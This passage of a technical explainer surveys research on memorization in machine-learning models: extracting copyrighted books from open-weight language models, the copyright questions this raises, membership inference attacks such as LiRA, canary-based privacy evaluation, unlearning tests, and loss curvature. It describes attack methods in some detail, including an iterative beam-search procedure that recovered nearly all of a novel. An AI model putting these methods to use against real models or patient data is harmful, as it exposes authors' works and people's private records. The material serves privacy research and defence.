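| 2.0 | 13.5% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Text with an ordinary average loss, such as 2.0, is far from the threshold. A single surprising word can also keep a passage below it. The word "english" in the restaurant query had a loss of 6.81 under the bigram model. In a 50-token passage, a loss that large would leave only 0.1 nats for the other 49 tokens.

### Coverage of a whole book

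To measure verbatim recall of a book, Cooper and colleagues calculate $p$ for a 100-token passage at its start, then move forward 10 characters and repeat until the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. They try many starting points because they don't know how the developer cut the book into sequences for training. A book's coverage at a threshold $\tau$ is the share of its characters that fall in at least one suffix with $p \ge \tau$.

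Coverage tends to be higher than the extraction rate. A 50-token suffix is roughly 200 characters long, so about 20 suffixes include any given character, and only one of them has to be extracted for that character to count as covered. If every twentieth suffix were extracted, the extraction rate would be 5% and coverage would be about 100%.

### Results for 200 books

The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 of them on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 to include popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta. The 200 books are therefore not a representative sample of Books3.

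Researchers extracted only about 0.6% of randomly sampled Books3 passages from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But the same model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3%. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, though many had more than 10%. The coverage measure is generous, but it could raise 0.6% to at most about 12%, so it can't explain the gap between the average and these two books.

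Coverage also depends on the threshold. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
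| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The 42% figure in Understanding AI's article *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* comes from an earlier version of the research and is close to the 43% in the table for a threshold of 50%. Mark Lemley, a law professor and one of the researchers, told the publication that they had expected about one or two percent.

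The average of 0.6% estimates the chance that a random passage from Books3 is extractable. This is useful for comparing training methods, but almost no help to an author who wants to know about one book. If all the books were the same length, a rate of 0.6% could mean that the model had memorized 0.6% of every book, or all of 1,200 books and nothing from the rest. Memorizing one more book completely would raise the average by 0.0005 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 passages would have only about a 5% chance of including anything from that book.

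A book's coverage in one model is also a poor predictor of its coverage in another model of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, coverage was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B. Coverage may be low because the prompt is short. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

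High coverage doesn't prove that someone can extract the whole book in one go, because each test supplies a fresh 50 tokens of the real text. Cooper and colleagues tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only "Mr. and Mrs. D" as the prompt. Their program generated 50 tokens at a time with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step instead of one. It fed the generated text back in as the next prompt, dropped the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, and inserted a heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most differences were in formatting and spelling. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

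### Testing the threshold on unseen text

The 0.1% threshold is a choice, and a capable model might reach it on predictable text that it never saw. Cooper and colleagues checked for this by running the test on four books published in 2025, after the Llama 3.1 models finished training. For Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they tested about 62,000 suffixes. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none had a probability of even 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the threshold.

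They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They could extract only famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably seen elsewhere. Extraction is therefore good evidence that a model memorized a text, but it doesn't show which source the model learned it from.

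If anything, the threshold is too strict for detecting memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired four Books3 titles with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations from older works, such as the repeated Edgar Allan Poe quotations in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the match for *The Hunger Games*. They then used the highest probability of any remaining suffix in the later book as the threshold for the earlier one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or average token losses of about 1.24 to 0.97.

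By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Each threshold comes from a single comparison book, so it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. But 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed a threshold 100,000 times higher.

Nobody could obtain most of this text by sampling. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of producing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a budget of 100,000 tries per suffix, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* was 12.3%. Cooper and colleagues now call text "extractably memorized" only if its probability is above the threshold derived from unseen text and it can be obtained within a realistic budget.

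Short suffixes cause the opposite problem, because a model can often predict them without having memorized the text. OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, exactly reproduced 7.54% of 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles it was trained on. The estimated false-positive rate, based on articles from after training, was 1.84%. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the five-word measure used in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't support that paper's claim that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The measure counts any match of five consecutive words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers also pool 100 outputs for each excerpt, so they compare the book with roughly a hundred times its own length in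 generated text. Their prompts include detailed summaries of the excerpts, which may give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that some of the matches, hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction.

### Near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test misses copies with trivial differences. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix of one passage with a probability of 14.3%. Its most probable continuation is a slightly different version, so the standard test counts the passage as not extracted. The versions they found within five edits of the original (inserting, deleting or replacing one token each) have a total probability of at least 71.6%.

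Calculating the full sum is infeasible because there are over a trillion ways to replace just two tokens in a 50-token suffix when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Estimating a probability near 0.1% by sampling would take about 100,000 samples per passage. Beam search instead keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the final versions within five edits gives a lower bound on the sum, using about as much compute as 20 samples. A memorized passage has few plausible alternatives at each step, so the search is likely to find the versions that contribute most to the sum.

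For OLMo 2 32B, the extraction rate on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data varied fourfold with the definition:

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates on articles written after training stayed close to zero, so the looser definition wasn't just letting in false positives.

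For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, allowing five edits added 1,606 extractable passages. In 80% of these, the exact suffix had zero probability because at least one of its tokens was outside the top 40. The differences were typically as small as the spacing around a dash. A formatting difference can therefore make the loss on an exact suffix infinite even when the model has memorized the passage.

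### Implications for copyright suits

Copyright suits over language models raise three main questions: whether training on a protected work is fair use (use that US law permits without the owner's consent), whether the model itself is a copy of the work, and whether its outputs are copies. The book results are relevant to the last two.

Cooper and colleagues think their results cause problems for both sides. Defendants say models contain only statistical correlations, and cite low average extraction rates as evidence that memorization is a rare bug. Those claims are hard to maintain for Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*. If a court decided that the model was a copy of the book, each download could count as distributing another copy. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order infringing models destroyed. Developers could still argue fair use, but that may be harder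 for a model they distribute than for training data they keep private.

The results also contradict the claim, sometimes made by plaintiffs, that a model is a copy of everything it trained on. Coverage of *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4% in every model tested. Many of the suits are class actions, whose members must share legal and factual issues. Since memorization varies so much, even between books by the same author, each author may need a separate test. A high average would not remove this difficulty, because it wouldn't show whose books the model had memorized.

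Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object to treating memorization as copying. They point out that the tests extract passages of *The Great Gatsby* by supplying other passages from the book. A PDF counts as a copy because standard software can reproduce the work from it, whereas extraction requires prior knowledge and deliberate effort. They would judge a model by its outputs instead. The objection is strong for most books, because recovering a whole book with 50-token prompts would require already having about half of it. It is much weaker for *Harry Potter*, which Cooper and colleagues recovered from a few words.

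Courts have disagreed about whether a model is a copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a German ruling that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics and a British ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the photographs at issue. US courts had not yet decided the question. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of these cases, told The Atlantic (*AI's Memorization Crisis*, 2026) that he wasn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or instructions for making one.

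Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. Under that test, a court would probably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. *The Da Vinci Code* is a harder case because the model has memorized most of the book, but a user could extract only about an eighth of it verbatim within 100,000 tries per passage.

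## Membership inference and the most exposed training record

Someone may be able to tell that a record was in a model's training data even if they can't extract the record. This is called membership inference. It may be harmless if the model trained on the general population, but *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in that model's training data also learns that the person has cancer.

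### A single loss threshold

Training lowers the loss on training examples, so in the simplest test the attacker picks one threshold and guesses that every record with a loss below it is a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with another 25,000 as non-members. The test was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

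But the test couldn't identify members with any confidence. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the test ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. A low loss is weak evidence of membership because a good classifier has a very low loss on an easy image whether or not it trained on that image. None of the 1% of images with the highest losses were members, so a high loss is strong evidence that the model didn't train on the image.

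### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), compares the loss on each record with what is normal for that record. The attacker trains a set of shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random halves of a similar dataset. Each record is then in the training data of half the shadow models, so one set of models is enough to test every record.

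For each record, the attacker collects the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the correct label and converts it to

$$\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The loss is $-\ln p$, so $\phi$ carries the same information, but its values roughly follow a normal distribution and the losses don't. The attacker fits one normal curve to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that didn't. The last step is to calculate $\phi$ for the target model and take the ratio of the two curves at that point:

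$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

A ratio well above 1 is evidence that the record was in the training data. If the fitted curves were exactly right, no other test based on the loss would identify more members at the same rate of false alarms.

Here is a made-up example with two images, in which all the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

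| | Boat on land | Ordinary cat |
|---|---|---|
| Mean $\phi$ of models trained with it | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean $\phi$ of models trained without it | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Target model's probability for the correct label | 0.95 | 0.9975 |
| Target model's loss | 0.051 | 0.0025 |
| Target model's $\phi$ | 2.94 | 5.99 |
| Likelihood ratio | 44 | 1.1 |

The loss on the cat is about 20 times lower than the loss on the boat, so a single threshold would rank the cat as the more likely member. LiRA provides almost no evidence that the cat was a member, because models that never trained on it do nearly as well. A probability of 0.95 for the boat would be very unusual from a model that had not trained on it.

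Because the attacker fits normal curves, they don't need to train enough shadow models to observe very rare scores directly. Carlini and colleagues needed only 1/400 as many models to match an earlier method that fitted no curve. They also describe an offline version that uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target model's $\phi$ would be for a non-member. The attacker can train these models before choosing which records to test. The offline version identified at most 20% fewer members than the full attack when both used the same number of models and wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members.

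### From average accuracy to confident identification

Researchers used to grade membership inference attacks by their accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues object that very different attacks can have the same average accuracy. Suppose attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both are 50.05% accurate, but attack A reveals with certainty whether one person in a thousand is a member, while attack B is useless.

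Another common measure, AUC, is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Attack A's AUC is only about 0.501. AUC averages over all thresholds, including those no attacker would use because they wrongly flag more than half of the non-members.

Carlini and colleagues instead recommend the true positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attack identifies, at a low false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. They typically set the FPR at 0.1% or 0.001%. These are some of their results at an FPR of 0.1%, with accuracy for comparison:

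| Test | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Separate loss threshold for each record | 1.7% | 56.3% | 7.4% | 69.1% |
| Confident guesses only for unusual records | 2.2% | 53.5% | 4.7% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

The single threshold is more accurate than the two tests directly below it in the table, though not more accurate than LiRA. It also has the lowest TPR of the four.

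A low FPR matters most when members are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 were in a training set. A test with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% is 60% accurate on an equal mix of members and non-members, but here it would flag 600 members and 39,600 other people. At LiRA's CIFAR-10 rates, a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker would flag 84 members and 99 others. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA's TPR was 2.2%, so the attacker would flag 22 members and about one other person.

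The gap between training and test accuracy, another average, is also a poor guide to this risk. Across the image datasets, a larger gap went with a higher attack AUC. But at low false-positive rates, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models, even though they had higher test accuracy (90% versus 65%).

### Name and shame

TPR at low FPR is still an average over all members. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) show what this average can hide, using a deliberately absurd defence they call "name and shame". The developer releases a single number instead of a useful model. The number is 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't.

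That person has no privacy at all. The number carries no information about anyone else, though, so an attacker can only guess about the other records. If the evaluation covers $|D|$ records, counting both members and non-members, then

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}.$$

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, random guessing would achieve a true positive rate of 0.1%. The attack's true positive rate is at most 0.102% with 50,000 records and at most 0.1001% with a million. The defence therefore looks more private as the dataset grows, although the exposed person is no better off. Averaging over more records dilutes that person's exposure, just as it hides a change in one example's loss.

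Aerni and colleagues point out that a person whose record leaks probably doesn't care whether 0.1% or 10% of the other records leak too. They propose reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate for the most exposed record.

### One image at a time

To measure how much exposure varies between examples in an ordinary dataset, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They set aside 64 as shadow models for LiRA and attacked the remaining 19,936.

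They first evaluated each target model in the usual way, with one threshold for all the images. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified an average of 4% of the members. Carlini and colleagues reported a higher rate, 8.4%, perhaps partly because they used 256 shadow models.

They then calculated a separate TPR and FPR for each image across all the target models. About 10,000 of the models had trained on any given image and about 10,000 hadn't. They set each image's threshold so that the attack gave a false alarm on at most 0.1% of the models that hadn't trained on it, or about ten models. For the most exposed image, the TPR was 99.9%. Choosing the highest of 50,000 estimates would normally overstate the true maximum, but with this many models per image the noise is small.

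Exposure dropped quickly after the top few images. When Aerni and colleagues pooled the 500 most exposed images, the true positive rate was 63%. These images are 1% of the dataset, so they would contribute only about 0.6 percentage points to an average over all the images.

The most exposed images were mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck", or ambiguous or atypical, such as an airplane without wings. The images with high memorization scores were of the same kinds. This isn't surprising, since both measurements compare models trained with and without an image. If an image's two LiRA curves are normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the TPR for that image is

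$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an FPR of 0.1%, this gives 82% for the boat in the made-up example and 0.5% for the cat.

Medical records are also unevenly exposed. Knolle and colleagues found that attacks on some patients almost always succeeded. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) builds on this result. It finds that training on a patient's past records also changes a model's predictions on that patient's future records, even when their health has changed. In some cases the model seems to recognize features of the patient rather than of the disease, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis even if no one attacks the model.

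### Canaries instead of thousands of models

Few developers can train 20,000 models. Measuring the true positive rate for a single record at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes far more than 1,000 attempts, each requiring another trained model. Pooling many records reduces the number of models needed, but if the records are a random sample, the result is again a population average.

Aerni and colleagues solve this by pooling scores only from canaries. Canaries were random strings inserted into text in "The Secret Sharer", but Aerni and colleagues use 500 CIFAR-10 images with random wrong labels. Each image is in the training data of a random half of 64 models. This gives 32,000 scores, about 16,000 of them from models that hadn't trained on the canary, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 16 false alarms.

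Mislabelled images work well as canaries because a model can't learn a random label from other examples. The probability it gives the wrong label is therefore low if it hasn't trained on the canary and high if it has memorized it. On undefended models, the TPR for canaries at each FPR was close to that of the most exposed real image, using 64 models instead of 20,000.

Using the 500 most exposed real images would have given the 63% figure, which is much too low. Inserting 500 similar unusual images as canaries wouldn't work either. If they all showed boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each image would be less exposed than if it were the only one.

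### Five defences and a tuned baseline

Aerni and colleagues used canaries to compare five defences that have no mathematical guarantee with DP-SGD, the standard form of differentially private training. One of the five, self-supervised learning, has two versions, SimCLR and MoCo. All the figures below are TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Method | How it works | Random images | Canaries | Test accuracy |
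|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Randomizes the reported probabilities but keeps their order | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | Learns from models that didn't train on the record in question | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| SimCLR | Learns image features without labels | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| MoCo | Learns image features without labels | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
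| DFKD | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | Limits each example's effect and adds noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | The same, tuned for accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | The same, tuned further | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| No defence | Ordinary training | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The models here trained on nearly the whole dataset instead of half of it, so the 13.4% for ordinary training isn't comparable with the earlier 4%.

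DFKD has the lowest TPR of the five defences on random images but the second highest on canaries. Information about individual records evidently reaches the final model, although DFKD's developers had reason to expect privacy because that model is never trained on real images. The synthetic images it is trained on are produced using another model that was trained on the real ones.

For HAMP, SimCLR and MoCo, the canary column uses a stronger attack designed for each defence, as well as different records. On MoCo, the stronger attack alone raised the TPR on random images from 2.0% to 23.6%, and switching to canaries then raised it to 65.0%. For RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, both columns use LiRA, so the whole increase comes from testing different records.

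DP-SGD did best although its formal guarantees were nearly meaningless. A guarantee with parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the TPR to roughly $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, any $\varepsilon$ above 6.9 allows a TPR of almost 100%. The medium-accuracy version had an $\varepsilon$ above 3,000, and the high-accuracy version had one above 100 million. Earlier studies had compared new defences with DP-SGD at much stronger guarantees, where its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% or less. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned it to match the other defences' accuracy.

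DP-SGD's advantage disappears as accuracy rises. When its accuracy increased from 91.1% to 91.8%, its TPR on canaries rose from 9.5% to 63.2%, close to DFKD's at the same accuracy. Feldman's long-tail theory could explain this. If a model needs to memorize rare examples to get the last few test images right, a very accurate model may have to expose some of those examples.

Canaries are artificial, and real records may be safer. SELENA is the best case for this objection, because ordinary mislabelled images gave a TPR of only 13.8%, and the 52.7% came from mislabelled images that each had a correctly labelled duplicate. SELENA's developers thought such pairs were unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found near-duplicates with different labels in CIFAR-10 itself, and one such record is enough to make the worst case bad. However, the experiments cover only one dataset, and there is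 no general method for finding the right canaries for a new defence.

### How reliable are the rates?

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that when researchers pool scores from many records and apply one threshold, the pooled FPR is the average of the records' individual FPRs. A pooled FPR of 0.1% could mean 0.1% for every record, or 1% for a tenth of them and zero for the rest. The pooled TPR then combines results from strict tests on some records and lenient tests on others.

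They fix this by rescaling the scores before pooling them. They subtract each record's mean score among models trained without it and divide by the standard deviation. One threshold then gives every record about the same FPR. With 64 shadow models, the rescaled estimates were close to the average per-record TPR measured with 4,096 models. Pooling without rescaling gave estimates that were too high.

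The other problem is that shadow models trained on random halves of one dataset share many training examples. Their scores therefore vary less than those of models trained on independent data, which makes members look easier to identify. If all the variation came from the choice of training examples, using half the dataset would halve the variance and make the two curves look 1.41 times as far apart, in standard deviations, as they should.

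This could affect the 99.9% figure, since those models also trained on random halves. If we assume normal curves with equal variances and apply the correction in full, the TPR for the most exposed image falls to about 90%, which is probably too large a reduction. Aerni and colleagues found that keeping the other training images fixed, instead of choosing them again for each model, hardly changed the attack's success. This suggests that most of the variation on CIFAR-10 comes from other sources, such as random initial weights, which the correction shouldn't change. Jälkö and colleagues found that the simple correction overcorrected on one of their datasets for this reason.

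They also say that searching for the most exposed record by TPR at low FPR would take too many models to be practical. They suggest considering a separate AUC for each record, calculated from the means and variances of its two curves, as Knolle and colleagues do. This AUC needs fewer models because it doesn't depend on rare scores, but it could miss a record that leaks completely in only a small share of training runs.

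### Finding exposed records without retraining

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, try to rank records by exposure using only the trained model. They start with linear regression, where they can calculate exactly how much the loss on a record would rise if the model hadn't trained on it. Let $e$ be the model's error on the record and $h$ its leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the record's input is unlike the others. With squared error as the loss, the rise is

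$$\Delta\ell = e^2\,\frac{2h - h^2}{(1-h)^2}.$$

For an error of 2, the rise is 0.08 if the leverage is 0.01 and 0.94 if the leverage is 0.1. The most exposed records are therefore both unusual and badly predicted. An unusual record with an error near zero has little exposure.

The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply an approximate version of this formula there. Scoring every record this way was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as training 200 shadow models for LiRA. They then checked what share of the 1% of training records most exposed to LiRA ranked in the top 5% by the new score. Choosing records at random would find 5% of them.

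| Dataset and model | Ranked by training loss | Ranked by the new score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Blood cell images, DINOv2 | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| Film reviews, fully fine-tuned BERT | 28.2% | 28.8% |
| Film reviews, BERT with only the last layer trained | 10.7% | 8.2% |

The score beat the training loss in seven of eight settings, though two of the wins were very small. The training loss does fairly well in this comparison because a high training loss is a sign of an exposed record. In the single-threshold attack, a low loss is the sign of membership. Both can hold because a difficult training record can have a higher loss than an easy one and still have a far lower loss than it would if the model had not trained on it.

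On CIFAR-10, a developer who checked the 1,250 training images with the highest scores would find about 157 of the 250 most exposed and miss 93. The scores are good enough for choosing candidates for a proper test, but they can't establish that no record is badly exposed. Dorseuil and colleagues note that deleting the flagged records often leaves other records exposed, so deletion wouldn't solve the problem either.

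### Language models up to a billion parameters

LiRA is much harder to run on language models because every shadow model takes a lot of compute to train. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a small GPT-2 model and identified 1.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That model had made 20 passes through half a million sentences, whereas large models are typically trained on most of their text only once.

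For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test LiRA under more realistic conditions. Each model had between 10 million and about a billion parameters and was trained on up to 50 million examples from C4, a large collection of web pages. Most experiments used 128 shadow models for each attack.

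In typical training, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, AUC ranged from 0.547 for the model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for the one with 85 million, with no steady trend by size. When Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed instead of increasing it with model size, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

Repeated passes also increased the risk. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half of its data raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. But at very low FPRs, the TPR was sometimes lower after later passes than after earlier ones. AUC can therefore rise while confident identification gets harder. An AUC below 0.7 also doesn't show that every record is safe.

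Hayes and colleagues also found that the attack on the 140-million-parameter model was more likely to identify text seen late in training, which fits the earlier evidence that models forget. Longer examples tended to be more exposed. Many examples had close to a 50% chance of identification, and this chance varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points. For those examples, changing the random seed can easily turn a guess of "member" into "non-member", so a single run of the attack is poor evidence about a particular document.

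Even among the 1,000 examples that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 287 weren't.

None of the 713 examples was extractable in practice. Hayes and colleagues calculated the probability of generating a 50-token suffix from each, as in the book experiments. The easiest would take about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. That is about a 1 in 100,000 chance per try, a hundredth of the 0.1% threshold in those experiments. The researchers found no correlation between membership inference and extraction.

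This result comes from one small model and only the examples with the highest LiRA scores. None of these was extractable, so there was little variation in extraction to correlate with anything. But there is good reason for LiRA scores and extractability to differ, because LiRA, like the memorization score, detects the effect of adding one record. It could therefore miss a passage that the model can recite because the training data contained many copies.

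### Checking whether a model has unlearned a record

The same comparison can test unlearning, which is meant to remove a record's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If unlearning works, the model's loss on the record should be similar to that of a model that never trained on it. A tester can train many models with the record, apply the unlearning method to each, and compare their losses on the record with those of models trained without it.

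The average loss over the deleted records can look normal even when the individual losses don't. Suppose models trained without two records have a loss of 0.5 on the first and 3.5 on the second. After unlearning, the model has a loss of 2.0 on each. The average is 2.0 in both cases, but the first record's loss is suspiciously high and the second's is suspiciously low. An attacker who knows what losses to expect on each record, with and without training on it, could identify both.

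In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues compared attacks tailored to each example with attacks that treat all examples alike. The tailored attacks were much stronger, and the usual tests had overstated how well unlearning protects privacy in both image and language models. Several unlearning methods reduced the exposure of some deleted examples but increased it for others. Unlearning could also increase the exposure of records that nobody had asked to delete.

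## Loss curvature for one example and for the whole dataset

A model can have a very low loss on a memorized example even though a slight change to the example or to the model's weights may raise that loss sharply. Loss curvature measures this sensitivity. Some researchers look for high curvature to find individual memorized examples. Others remove weight directions with low curvature to stop a language model from reciting its training text. Both approaches can work because the second averages curvature over a dataset, and the weight directions used for memorization have higher curvature than other directions on a memorized example but lower curvature on average.

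### Curvature in the weights and in the input

Suppose training has ended at a point where the slope of the loss is zero. If the weights move a distance $\epsilon$ in some direction, the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\epsilon^2$, where $c$ is the curvature in that direction. For a step of 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.005 nats if the curvature is 1 and by about 0.5 nats if it is 100.

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight. The curvature in the direction of any unit vector $b$ is $b^\top H b$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature in that direction. The Hessian of an average loss is the average of the Hessians for the individual examples, so it can hide the curvature for individual examples, just as the average loss can hide changes in their losses.

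A researcher can also keep the weights fixed and take second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, such as the pixels of an image. This input curvature describes one example, while weight curvature can describe one example or a whole dataset, because all the examples share the same weights.

The loss's curvature with respect to the input is related to its curvature with respect to the weights. If a network's first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$, any small change in $x$ has the same effect on that example's loss as some change in $W$. But the two curvatures are different measurements, so an experiment on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

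### Input curvature as a memorization score

In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) score each training image by the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to that image. They square the eigenvalues so that positive and negative curvature don't cancel.

They estimate this sum without calculating the Hessian. They move every pixel up or down by the same small amount, choosing each direction at random, and measure how much the gradient of the loss changes. They average the squared change over several sets of random directions and over all passes through the training data. This takes one training run, whereas Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models to get their memorization scores.

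The images with low curvature were typical of their class, and those with high curvature were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, much like the images with high memorization scores. The cosine similarity between the curvature and memorization scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than correlations of the same size would be, because cosine similarity can be high even for unrelated sets of positive numbers. It is about 0.75 for two unrelated sets spread evenly between 0 and 1. This baseline is lower, though still above zero, when most scores are close to zero, as many memorization scores are.

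A test with deliberately wrong labels is easier to interpret. When 1% of the labels were wrong, a random mislabelled image had higher curvature than a random correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% of the time on CIFAR-100. Confident learning, an established method that uses predicted probabilities to look for label errors, scored 92.4% and 83.1%. With 10% of the labels wrong, the two methods were about equal.

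Garg and colleagues also used curvature to find duplicate images with different labels, which the memorization scores had missed. When they trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to such pairs, such as the same photo labelled "girl" and "baby". To fit both labels, a network has to change its prediction between two almost identical inputs, which requires very high curvature.

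### A theoretical bound and a binned test

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason for the relationship. If the loss never exceeds $L_{\max}$, then under several assumptions the memorization score $m_i$ satisfies

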